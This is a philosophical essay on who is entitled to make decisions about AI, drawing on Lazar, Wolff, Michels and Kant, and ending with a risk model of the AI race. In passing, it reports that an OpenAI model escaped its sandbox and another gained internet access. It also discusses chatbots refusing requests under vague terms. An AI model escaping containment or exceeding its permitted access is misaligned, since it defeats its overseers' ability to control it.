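# Who decides about AI: how developers and governments justify deciding for others, and how that is contested

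## Who makes the decisions about AI, and when power over others needs justifying

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small number of governments regulate these companies, buy from them or restrict them. Decisions by these companies and governments affect people in nearly every country, most of whom have no part in making them. Political philosophers have long asked what entitles anyone to decide for others. They have mostly asked this about states, but the question also applies to companies.

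Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced a version of it on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025. As Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports, the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He also said that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for wanting regulation. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) prints a longer version, in which Cooper remarks that nobody has voted on such a "massive societal change" and Amodei agrees. (That article appeared on November 30, 2026, and wrongly dates the interview to the same month.)

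In February 2026 Amodei went further, saying on an Indian podcast that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" and that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading the companies (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In September he told CBS that it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology, according to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026).

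Amodei concedes that nobody gave him a mandate, which leaves open whether he needs one. Nobody elected the heads of car companies or publishing houses either, and few people think they need a popular vote before choosing next year's cars or books. Whether the head of an AI company needs a mandate depends largely on what exactly the company decides, and for whom.

### Five decisions and who takes them

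At least five kinds of decision are at issue.

- Whether to train a model. The developer decides. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, 2026, and said so on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
- When to release a model, or whether to withhold it. The developer decides this as well. Anthropic held back Mythos, a particularly powerful model, from general release. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, discussed whether it should have done so in an interview, Reason's *Anthropic Co-Founder* (2026).
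- What values the model follows. Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude, a document that lays down how the model should behave. Together with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, it once convened around 1,000 Americans to help update the text. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical essay, objects that the companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice.
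- Who gets access. Here a government had a hand in the matter. Anthropic refused to let the Trump administration use Claude without certain limits, including one on fully autonomous weapons, as CBS News' *AI company Anthropic's Dario Amodei* relates. In February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on the company's technology in all federal use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from doing business with it, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.
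- Whether to pause. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company chose when to stop and also judged when it was safe to start again.

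So the developer made the decision, except over access, and American federal law left it largely free to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that, at the time of the *60 Minutes* report, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. Rogelberg wrote in February 2026 that there were still no federal prohibitions, although 38 states had adopted their own transparency and safety measures.

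Few organisations are in a position to make these decisions, mainly because computing power is so expensive. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and that since the end of 2025 it has committed $417 billion under agreements that run for up to 20 years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year spending went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, rather than on serving customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide much of the money and most of the machines, and they also sell Claude and compete with it, so the group of firms with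 a say is slightly larger than the list of developers.

Expertise is scarce too. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its business risks. The company began in 2021, when Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI, so two of the leading developers grew out of a single research staff.

All this explains why so few people can make decisions about AI, but not whether they have the right to. Answering that requires a more precise idea of power.

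### Power, authority and legitimacy

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) separates "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is ability. For example, an image generator gives someone who cannot draw the power to make an attractive picture. "Power over" is a relation between agents. At a minimum, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can change his interests by breaking his arm. She can change his options by threatening to break it unless he hands over his employer's secrets, so that he can no longer keep quiet and stay unhurt. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, perhaps by showing him evidence that society would benefit if the secrets came out. This last method still counts as power, even though it is honest and might do good. Alice also has power over Bob before she does any of these things, because what matters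 is that she could substantially change his interests, options or beliefs.

Some theorists hold that social structures, the networks of roles, incentives and norms that nobody in particular designed, also have power over people. Lazar reserves the term "power" for agents, including organised groups such as companies. He argues that structures give some people power over others, but an agent has to exercise it. Amodei may well have come to lead such a consequential company "almost by accident", but what he does there is not accidental, because Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos and to refuse the government's terms.

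Lazar measures power in three ways. Its *degree* is how substantial and robust its effects on a person are, including the risks the powerful expose people to as well as the harm they do. Its *scope* is how much of a person's life and how many of their choices it affects. Its *concentration* is how many people one agent holds it over. Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and informs bail decisions in the United States. In the past, nobody could influence bail across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Small effects also add up, so someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent has a great deal of power over the electorate despite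 having hardly any over each voter.

By these measures, the five AI decisions look rather different. The choice of Claude's values may make little difference to most single conversations, so its degree is often low. But one set of rules covers all users, and its scope widens as people bring more of their work and private questions to the model. Training raises the question of degree. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei resists giving a single figure, arguing that the outcome depends on choices companies and governments have yet to make. Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement about the whole field and could be far too high. But if the risk is substantial, developers together expose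 everyone alive to it, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Power is the ability to do something, while authority is the right to take a particular decision for others. Most philosophers think a state's authority also gives the people it decides for a duty to comply. Power and authority can exist separately. A kidnapper has power but no authority, and a court whose orders nobody enforces has authority but very little power.

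Legitimacy, in the moral sense, is the rightful standing to exercise power. People can be mistaken about who has it. They may accept a propagandist who lacks it or fail to accept an honest regulator who has it. Much of the literature on AI uses the same word for the acceptance itself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) follows sociologists in defining legitimacy as the widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. A clearer name for that belief is perceived legitimacy.

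Abiri's main evidence concerns social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard and how. Providing a useful service evidently does not guarantee public acceptance. Abiri expects AI developers to face the same trouble, because they write the "constitutions" and guardrails of their models without giving the public a recognised part in writing them. This finding concerns what people accept. A company could in principle win them over with good advertising without becoming any more entitled to its power.

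### Why good results are not enough

Lazar argues against judging AI companies only by the benefits and harms they produce and who bears them. He says that power over others raises three objections even before we consider what it is for.

One reason power over others needs justifying is that it can threaten individual freedom. On the simplest view, people are free when nobody interferes with their choices. Others add that people are less free whenever someone could interfere arbitrarily, a condition republican philosophers call domination. Still others add that freedom requires decent options and accurate information. Power can threaten freedom in all these senses, though Lazar grants that AI often increases people's freedom too.

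Social equality is another reason that power over others needs justifying. Citizens of an egalitarian society differ in wealth and talent, but they have the same basic rights and the same chance to help set the terms on which they live together. If Alice has power over Bob and he has none over her, they stand in a hierarchy even if she treats him kindly.

The remaining objection appeals to collective self-determination, a group's ability to shape its shared life according to its own values. When a few executives set the terms for everyone and their choices do not in any way express the group's will, the group is to that extent not governing itself.

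These objections are presumptive, meaning that they count against power but are not always decisive. Lazar distinguishes between overriding them and resolving them. Suppose an engineer with no official position orders a town to evacuate before a flood. The lives she saves may override every objection, but the townspeople can still fairly ask who put her in charge. To resolve the objections so that no such complaint remains, power has to meet three standards.

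The "what" standard, or substantive justification, requires that power serve justified ends, such as well-being or a fair distribution. The "how" standard, or procedural legitimacy, concerns how power is used. Drawing on the rule of law, Lazar says those in power should treat like cases alike, let people understand why they made a decision and contest it, and risk dismissal for persistent misconduct. Much of this is usually called accountability. The "who" standard, or proper authority, requires that the people exercising power be entitled to it. What entitles them varies with the institution, but Lazar argues that, generally, the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people.

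Lazar allows that "how" and "who" matter most when the stakes are high and when someone uses power to govern, that is, to set and enforce rules for others. This is why the car maker doesn't need a mandate. Whether AI developers govern is more open to dispute. Lazar points to chatbots that refuse requests under vague terms of service and give the user no recourse. Developers describe such refusals as a way of aligning models with human values. He accepts that this is partly true but argues that the refusals also govern users. The argument seems weaker for a refusal that a user can get around by trying another product, and much stronger for a decision to train a dangerous model, which nobody can opt out of.

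### Google, Apple and the Covid apps

Lazar's own test case, contact-tracing apps in the Covid-19 pandemic, separates the "what" from the "who" unusually well. Infected people can pass on the virus before they have symptoms, and when a contact tracer calls, they may have forgotten whom they met or never have known the names of the people near them. Smartphones could help by recording which other phones had been nearby. The apps seemed likely to work best if they passed this information to human tracers, but that could mean a central database of people's close contacts, which would clearly reduce privacy.

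Reasonable people could disagree about the trade-off between privacy and public health. A contact-tracing app could work properly on Android phones and iPhones only through the Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed for the purpose. The two companies adopted a decentralised design, which could notify people of an exposure but could not support manual tracing. Health authorities might have expected to settle the trade-off for their own countries, but a government that weighed the two values differently had no good way to act on its view.

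If Google and Apple were right that the danger of a central database outweighed the help it would have given contact tracers, their choice meets the "what" standard. If they also explained their reasons, treated every country alike and heard complaints, it meets the "how" standard too. Lazar would still find it deeply counterintuitive that the companies, rather than the health authorities of liberal democracies, had the authority to make that choice. This objection would not apply if those authorities had chosen the same protocol, even though the code would have been identical. If they had chosen a worse protocol, their choice would have met the "who" standard but failed the "what" standard.

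Google and Apple had serious reasons for their decision. They owned the software and had to design it one way or another. They were also supplying governments of every kind, and a protocol that allowed central databases might have made one available to regimes outside the "liberal democracies" Lazar refers to. These reasons support the design, or not leaving the choice to just any government, and they may show that the companies did the best thing open to them. But they do not show that two firms were entitled to make the choice for the democracies as well.

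OpenAI's pauses fit the same pattern. Someone can think the company was right to stop training after its models broke out of their confinement, and still ask why OpenAI got to decide when resuming was safe enough for everyone else. Lazar makes this criticism of AI safety research in general, arguing that a reliably safe and beneficial model meets the "what" standard, but that whoever uses it to govern others must still meet the other two. He does not think consulting the public is enough to meet them while the company keeps the final decision, an objection that would apply to the consultation of 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution.

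In the dispute over access to Claude, the Trump administration can cite its election by American voters as grounds for deciding, at least about what its own forces and agencies use. Anthropic has no such mandate. Amodei objected instead to how the government acted, calling its measures "retaliatory and punitive". Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026. A judge in California ruled for the company, while one in Washington sided with the government in a separate, narrower case. According to Hindustan Times, both sides are appealing.

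## The argument that powerful institutions cannot avoid deciding for others

However the courts settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, somebody will decide how the American military uses Claude, and most of the people who live with the results will have had no say. A defender of either side could reply that this is true of almost anything a large institution does. If so, Anderson Cooper's question about who elected the heads of AI companies picks out nothing special about them. In numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

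1. Large institutions affect people who never chose to deal with them.
2. Holding back is also a choice, and it affects people too.
3. No large institution can get the agreement of everyone it affects.
4. So a large institution decides for others whatever it does.
5. It makes no sense to blame an institution merely for doing what it cannot avoid.
6. So "you are deciding for others" cannot, by itself, be an objection to an AI developer or a government.

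The first premise is hard to deny. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) mentions Aladdin, an investment platform that belongs to the finance company BlackRock and manages $22 trillion of assets. Many people whose pensions or employers depend on those assets have probably never heard of it. The second and third premises need more support.

### Why there is often no neutral option

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people relied on search engines and social media for health information. Lazar thinks the platforms' intentions were broadly good, but they still had to choose what to show and what to put first. People disagree deeply about which information matters, so no ranking could be neutral. Putting official advice first favours the health authorities, while ranking by popularity favours whoever is best at attracting attention. Lazar concludes that the platforms "cannot avoid exercising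 power".

A social network that stops moderating leaves its users exposed to one another, and the more aggressive ones gain power over the rest. Lazar therefore argues that the power to govern relations between users is sometimes morally necessary. He also thinks that people gain too much from these services to give them up, and that the harms do not justify outlawing them. So the power will remain, and the open question is how anyone may properly hold it.

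This reasoning fits a firm that already runs a service people depend on. Google has to put search results in some order. A developer that has released a chatbot has to decide how it answers questions about abortion, and refusing to answer is one of the options. The decision to train a more powerful model is different, because it comes before anyone depends on that model.

Suppose a chemical company decides not to build a plant. The nearby town loses jobs it might have had, so the decision affects people. But hardly anyone would say the company has exercised power over the residents in the way it would by polluting their air, since they have a claim to clean air but not to a chemical plant.

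So premise 2 is true if it means only that holding back has effects, but this does not show that holding back needs as much justification as going ahead. Sometimes it does, as when a regulator refuses to approve a vaccine. The refusal stops willing patients from getting the vaccine from a willing manufacturer, and some of them may die. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from general release presumably left some people worse off too, but they would have a complaint like the patients' only if they had some claim to Anthropic's model.

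### Why an institution cannot get everyone's agreement

An institution could not be accused of deciding for others if everyone agreed to what it did. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff argues that only unanimous agreement would give even a state authority over free people.

Wolff takes authority to include a right to be obeyed, and obeying someone means doing what he says because he says it. But Wolff thinks that people's primary obligation is autonomy, which means taking responsibility for what they do by making the final judgement about it themselves. An autonomous person may do what the law requires, but only after deciding for herself that she ought to. She therefore never obeys the state in Wolff's sense, and it has no authority over her.

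Wolff uses the example of a sinking ship to show that a person can follow orders without conceding that anyone has a right to command him. The captain gives orders for manning the lifeboats, and everyone else is following them. A passenger decides to do the same because confusion would harm everyone. He would make the same choice if another passenger had started giving the orders and people were following those.

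Wolff thinks one arrangement, unanimous direct democracy, would reconcile authority with autonomy. Every member votes on every issue, and a single vote against a proposal defeats it, so members live only under laws they have willed. Wolff thinks this can work for years in a community with a shared ideal, such as some Israeli kibbutzim, or among people who all see that they gain by cooperating. The arrangement breaks down once members disagree about something important.

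Wolff argues that the usual substitutes for unanimity fail. Under a system of elected representatives, voters rarely find a candidate who shares their opinions. He imagines an election about four issues, with three, four, two and three options, which makes 72 possible platforms but only a handful of candidates on the ballot. Majority rule binds the minority to laws they voted against. Even if everyone once promised to accept the majority's decisions, Wolff says, that promise gave up their autonomy, and they could equally have promised to obey a dictator whom they picked each day by lot.

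This is a demanding standard of autonomy. If someone decides, after thinking about it, that a fair vote should settle a disagreement, and then accepts the result when she loses, Wolff would say she has forfeited her autonomy on that matter. Yet he allows that forfeiting autonomy can be reasonable, as when patients let a doctor decide their treatment, and it is unclear why it should never be reasonable in politics.

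Premise 3 depends only on Wolff's point that unanimity is unworkable in a large and divided population, not on his full conclusion. That point is surely right for a model that affects people in nearly every country. The full conclusion would not give a developer any authority, though a developer might be tempted by it because it would mean that Congress has no more authority than the developer. Wolff also says that institutions that equally lack authority can deserve different degrees of support, so people would still have to choose between them.

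### Why a few people end up in charge

An institution could also escape the charge if the people it affects ran it themselves. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels explains why this tends to fail. He studied socialist parties and trade unions, whose members believed in equality and tried hard to keep their leaders in check. In the early leagues of Italian agricultural workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and the league's representative needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating with employers.

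Such rules suit a small group. Ten thousand members cannot meet regularly or settle every dispute in person, so they appoint delegates. As the work grows more complicated, the delegates need legal knowledge and a talent for public speaking, and the organisation starts to train them. The German socialists opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counts for 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the movement, 49 got posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to return to manual labour. The officials learn far more than the members, who receive only summary reports, and the members' control comes to exist only in name. "Who says organization, says oligarchy," Michels concludes. Later writers call this the iron law of oligarchy.

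"Law" is probably too strong a word for Michels's claim. He relied mainly on European parties and unions, and sociologists have since pointed to exceptions such as the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that stayed notably democratic. His argument also concerns members and their leaders, whereas most people affected by AI do not belong to any body that lets them elect or remove a developer's chief executive. They lack even the weak control that Michels found in the parties.

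Michels thought it would be a mistake for people to resign themselves to oligarchy and stop looking for limits on the power of the few. He wanted to know how far democracy was achievable at a given time. He retells a fable in which a dying peasant tells his sons that there is treasure in his field. They dig everywhere and find none, but the digging improves the soil and they live better for it. Michels compares democracy to the treasure because he thinks people won't find it but will gain by searching. If he is right, a few people will run any large institution, but how much power they have over everyone else can still vary a great deal.

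### Four decisions compared

The premises apply to many institutions besides AI companies. The table below compares typical versions of four decisions. Details vary by country, and a particular factory or regulator may be better or worse than the one described.

| Decision | Scale | Reversibility | Exit | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory emits smoke | Mainly a town or region | The smoke stops when the furnace does, but illness and contamination can remain | Residents would have to move | Permit hearings, lawsuits, elections |
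| A regulator approves a vaccine | A country | The regulator can withdraw approval, but patients cannot return a dose | People can decline, unless the state makes vaccination compulsory | Courts and the legislature that oversees the regulator |
| A firm changes a search ranking | Up to billions of users, and the businesses they look for | The firm can restore the old ranking, but a bankrupt shop may not reopen | Users can switch, but a shop needs to be where its customers search | Often just a complaint to the firm |
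| A developer releases a powerful model | Users and, if the risks are serious, everyone else | The developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded | Users can stop using it, but bystanders cannot escape its effects | Little before release, lawsuits afterwards |

All four decisions affect people who had no part in them, and none could wait for unanimous agreement. Premise 2 fits the search firm best, because any order of results favours somebody, and fits the factory worst. If only the premises mattered, "you are deciding for others" would be about as strong an objection to the regulator as to the developer. Most people would probably judge the two differently, and the table shows possible reasons.

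In the vaccine case, the manufacturer makes the vaccine and a regulator decides whether the public may have it. A frontier developer usually both builds its models and decides whether to release them, so it judges the safety of a product it has spent heavily on and hopes to sell. The factory case falls in between because the owners choose how to run the factory, but a public authority can limit the smoke.

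Complaining after a decision helps less when the decision is hard to reverse. A shopkeeper who persuades a search firm that its new ranking is unfair may get her customers back. But once strangers have copies of a dangerous model, even a court that upholds every complaint cannot undo the release, so people need a chance to object beforehand. Bystanders also need that chance, because they cannot protect themselves by switching to another product.

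The more people a decision affects, the more hopeless it is to seek everyone's agreement, which strengthens premise 3. But power is also more concentrated, so there is more to justify. A developer releasing a powerful model therefore has the strongest grounds for saying that it could never get everyone's agreement, but others also have the most reason to ask why the decision should be the developer's.

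### From "someone must decide" to "we may decide"

Someone must decide about AI, but that doesn't show that a particular company or government may do so, and it certainly doesn't show that the decision may be made in secret or without hearing objections. Similarly, a football match needs a referee because the players will never all agree on every call, but that doesn't entitle the home team's manager to referee, or to award penalties however he likes.

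This is where the argument goes wrong. It makes no sense to blame an institution merely for what it cannot avoid (step 5), but a developer can avoid a good deal. It could give its reasons in advance, let an outside body approve each release, or not train the model. People who complain that a developer is deciding for others usually have such alternatives in mind, and step 6 does not answer their complaint.

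The argument defeats one careless objection, that developers must never affect people without their agreement. No hospital or parliament could meet that demand either. A critic has to say who else should decide, or what the developer should do differently.

Lazar accepts that the power of digital platforms is inescapable but still holds it to his three standards. For example, someone has to settle disputes about what people may post on Facebook, and the company set up an Oversight Board to do so. Lazar finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But he thinks it has no right to govern, because its authority comes from a decision Facebook made alone.

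He makes an exception for decisions within an agent's own domain, where it may do as it likes. A developer could claim that releasing a model falls within its domain, much as choosing next year's books falls within a publisher's. This is plausible for a model that affects only the people who choose to use it, but much less so for one that exposes bystanders to serious danger.

### Holding power provisionally

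The developer does better to claim only that no authorised body has made rules for the decision, that the decision cannot wait, and that it will therefore decide for now. In return, it accepts a duty to help create such a body and to hand the decision over when that body is ready.

This reasoning has a model in Immanuel Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, Kant held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a "civil condition", meaning life with others under public law, to realise and preserve that freedom. He developed much of the argument by asking how people can come to own things.

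A farmer who fences off a field where there is no state tells everyone else to keep out, though none of them agreed to it. Kant thought that people can have rights to what they acquire before a state exists, but only provisional ones. If a neighbour disputes the boundary, both of them may be sincere, but neither has the standing to settle the matter for the other, even if the farmer is right. Only a common judge under public law has that standing and can make her right conclusive.

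The farmer therefore has a duty to leave the state of nature, Kant's term for life without public law. According to *Kant on Property Rights and the State*, Kant held that others who share her territory can justifiably force her to do so. He also held that only freedom can justify restricting freedom, so he could not defend this force by citing the other benefits of living under a state.

John Locke thought that property rights could be fully conclusive without a state. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, sets Kant against this view and argues that Kant's solution covers all political authority, including the power to make laws, enforce them and apply them to particular cases. He adds that the same question arises for any choice of public policy. This extends the argument from property to political power in general, but applying it to a private company is a further step. Kant's farmer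 has no state to turn to, while AI developers operate under governments. But none of these governments answers to everyone the developers' models affect.

A provisional right may not be a right at all. If the neighbours have no duty to respect the farmer's fence until there is a judge, she seems to have no right to the field, but if they do have that duty, her decision already binds them. A developer can avoid this problem by claiming only that it is permitted to act, not that anyone must obey it. Its position is then like that of the passenger on Wolff's ship who gives orders because somebody has to.

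Lazar similarly grants that unaccountable power may occasionally be the only way to achieve a vital goal, as when a government takes emergency powers against a grave threat. But he expects such cases to be rare, and he sees no excuse for overriding objections to the power if someone could answer them without unreasonable sacrifice.

### Who judges that nobody else can act

The permission applies only when no authorised body can act, and the developer will usually be the one to decide that none can. Like the farmer, it is then ruling on a dispute to which it is a party.

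The American case leaves much room for disagreement. In early 2026 federal law still left developers largely free, although most states had rules of their own. Congress may have failed to act, in which case developers should be pressing it to legislate. Or it may have chosen to leave the matter to the companies, which would give them permission from an elected body. That is more than a provisional claim, though only Americans elected Congress. Where a state law does cover a decision, a developer cannot claim that nobody is able to act just because it thinks the law is a poor one.

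Under a stricter version of the argument, a court or legislative committee would judge whether there is a gap, and the developer's permission would end on a fixed date unless someone else renewed it. Without such a judge, the developer can at least show publicly that it asked for rules and gave officials the information they needed to write them. Amodei's discomfort with his own power and his call for regulation are a first step toward what this argument would require of him.

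Lobbying is a harder test. A developer that works to stop any regulator from gaining power over it cannot use the lack of oversight as an excuse, because it helped to create that lack, just as a trustee who hides a will cannot keep the estate on the ground that no heir has come forward. Opposing a particular bill is different, because the bill may be badly drafted or may give power to officials who would abuse it. It then matters what the developer supports instead, whether that alternative would take away some decisions the developer would rather keep, and whether the developer complies when it loses. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, it put the dispute before judges who had authority over both sides. This is roughly what Kant asks of the farmer and her neighbour, though both sides would also have to accept the final ruling.

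Even a sincere developer may find it hard to give up the power to decide for others. Michels describes delegates whom members elected for a definite purpose, but who came to see the office as theirs by right and held it for life. He observed that laws passed to control leaders gradually weaken, while the leaders keep their power. A company also has a financial reason to resist giving up control, since a regulator with the power to forbid training could make much of Anthropic's long-term spending on computing pointless.

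Power is provisional only if it also leaves the authorised body something to decide. The farmer can give up her field if a court rules against her, but later regulators cannot undo a developer's decision to let anyone download a dangerous model, so this argument does not permit that decision. Delay also does harm, which may be just as irreversible for someone with an illness that a better model might help to cure. But a regulator can still choose to allow something that a developer has withheld. By this standard, OpenAI could justify pausing its training in August and September 2026 more easily than resuming in October on its own judgement that doing so was safe.

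## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A developer that claims only provisional power still has to explain why it builds powerful models at all. Such developers usually argue that holding back would achieve little because someone less careful would build the models instead.

This argument claims that advanced AI is coming whatever any particular person or company does, and that a careful developer should therefore be among the leaders. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, a woman who is sure that somebody will open a casino in her town need not conclude that she should open one.

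### Whether advanced AI is inevitable

Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, makes a broad version of the first claim. *The chilling truth about the AI industry*, by Baggs and Goodall, reports his view that AI will inevitably dominate people's lives, so the sooner they embrace it the better. The journalist Karen Hao replied that Blair was spreading the idea that "no one has agency in this", which she called deeply anti-democratic. She argued that democracy assumes people can shape their future, so it would have little point if they could not stop one of the main forces shaping it.

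Hao's reply explains why the claim matters, but it does not prove that AI can be stopped. British voters have no say over a laboratory in California or Beijing, but they can influence whether their hospitals use AI and where companies may build data centres. Blair's claim is mostly about accepting AI into daily life, where a national government has the most control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others.

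In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple, essentially data and computing power, that its creation was probably inevitable once humans had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

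Even if someone was always going to build powerful AI, when and how carefully they would build it could still vary. Amodei (2026) agrees that the level of care is not fixed, writing in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The timing is harder to settle, and it became the main subject of dispute during 2026.

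### Why a careful developer would join the race

Both claims appear in a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk, which a lawsuit later made public. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

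Anthropic's reasoning is similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that refusing to build AI either denies people its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be reckless. In the November essay, he says the company was founded on the theory that its existence could lower the total risk from AI.

He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic is supposed to set an example that competitors have to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, when new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

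Governments and companies make much the same argument when the rival is China. Anthropic states in a policy paper on AI in 2028 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

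Hao has heard this argument often. She says AI leaders promise heaven, such as a cure for cancer, if they succeed and warn of hell if someone worse takes over, and that they present themselves as the "good guys". She objects that they use this argument to justify acting on behalf of billions of people they do not answer to.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a careful developer is deciding whether to enter the race, and a careless one will lead if it stays out. The decision depends on four quantities:

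- *q* is the chance that the careful developer's presence changes who leads.
- *r1* is the risk of catastrophe if a careful developer leads.
- *r2* is the risk of catastrophe if a careless developer leads.
- *a* is the risk that the careful developer's entry adds by speeding up the race, whoever wins.

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is *r2*. If it enters, the risk falls to *r1* with probability *q* and otherwise remains *r2*, but *a* comes on top in either case. The total is then *r2* − *q*(*r2* − *r1*) + *a*. So entry lowers the total risk only if

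*q*(*r2* − *r1*) > *a*.

As an invented example, let *q* = 0.2, *r1* = 0.10 and *r2* = 0.15. Before counting the faster race, entry reduces the risk by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, from 15% to 14%. If the faster race adds 2 percentage points, the total is 16%, so the developer has increased the risk even though it is more careful than its rival. Entry would reduce the risk only if *q* were above 0.4 or the gap between *r1* and *r2* were more than twice as large.

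The philosopher Bernard Williams described an easier case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more zeal. By accepting, George certainly keeps that person out of the job and probably slows the research, so *q* is 1 and *a* is negative. (Williams still thought George could rightly refuse.) A new AI company does not take a rival's place, because its rivals keep working and now have one more competitor.

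People disagree about every quantity in the model. The difference between *r1* and *r2* matters more than how high either one is. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. Soares says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%. He also thinks human security measures will be futile once AI starts seriously improving itself. If so, careful and careless developers run nearly the same risk, and replacing a careless developer with a careful one gains almost nothing. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", which would make the difference large if rivals chose badly. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes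 Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not.

The other two quantities are linked because a developer raises its chance of leading by competing harder, which also speeds up the race. Amodei admits to this "real tension", saying that a leading company can influence others more but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In November 2026 ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. But *a* depends on how much Anthropic has sped up everyone else, which is very hard to measure because nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without it.

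The model also omits the example a careful company sets, which is central to Amodei's case. Suppose, again with an invented number, that Anthropic's example lowers the risk under a careless leader from 15% to 13%. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk if Anthropic enters is now 14.4%, lower than if it had stayed out. This may be the better defence of the company, because it applies even if a rival wins. But Amodei says in a note that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so it is a stronger reason for taking part in the industry than for trying to be first.

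Finally, the model includes only catastrophes. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a faster race might save people in the same position. A calculation that includes such benefits should also include harms short of catastrophe, such as job losses.

### When every rival makes the same argument

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic. Both companies can argue that China would build it anyway, and Chinese officials can say the same of the United States. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

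Companies that each enter the race expecting to be the careful leader cannot all be more careful than one another. Suppose three such companies enter, and each adds 2 percentage points to the risk. Together they add 6 points, which is more than the 5-point gap between a careful and a careless leader in the example above. Even if their entry guaranteed that a careful company would lead, the total risk would be 16%, compared with 15% if they had stayed out and the careless company had led.

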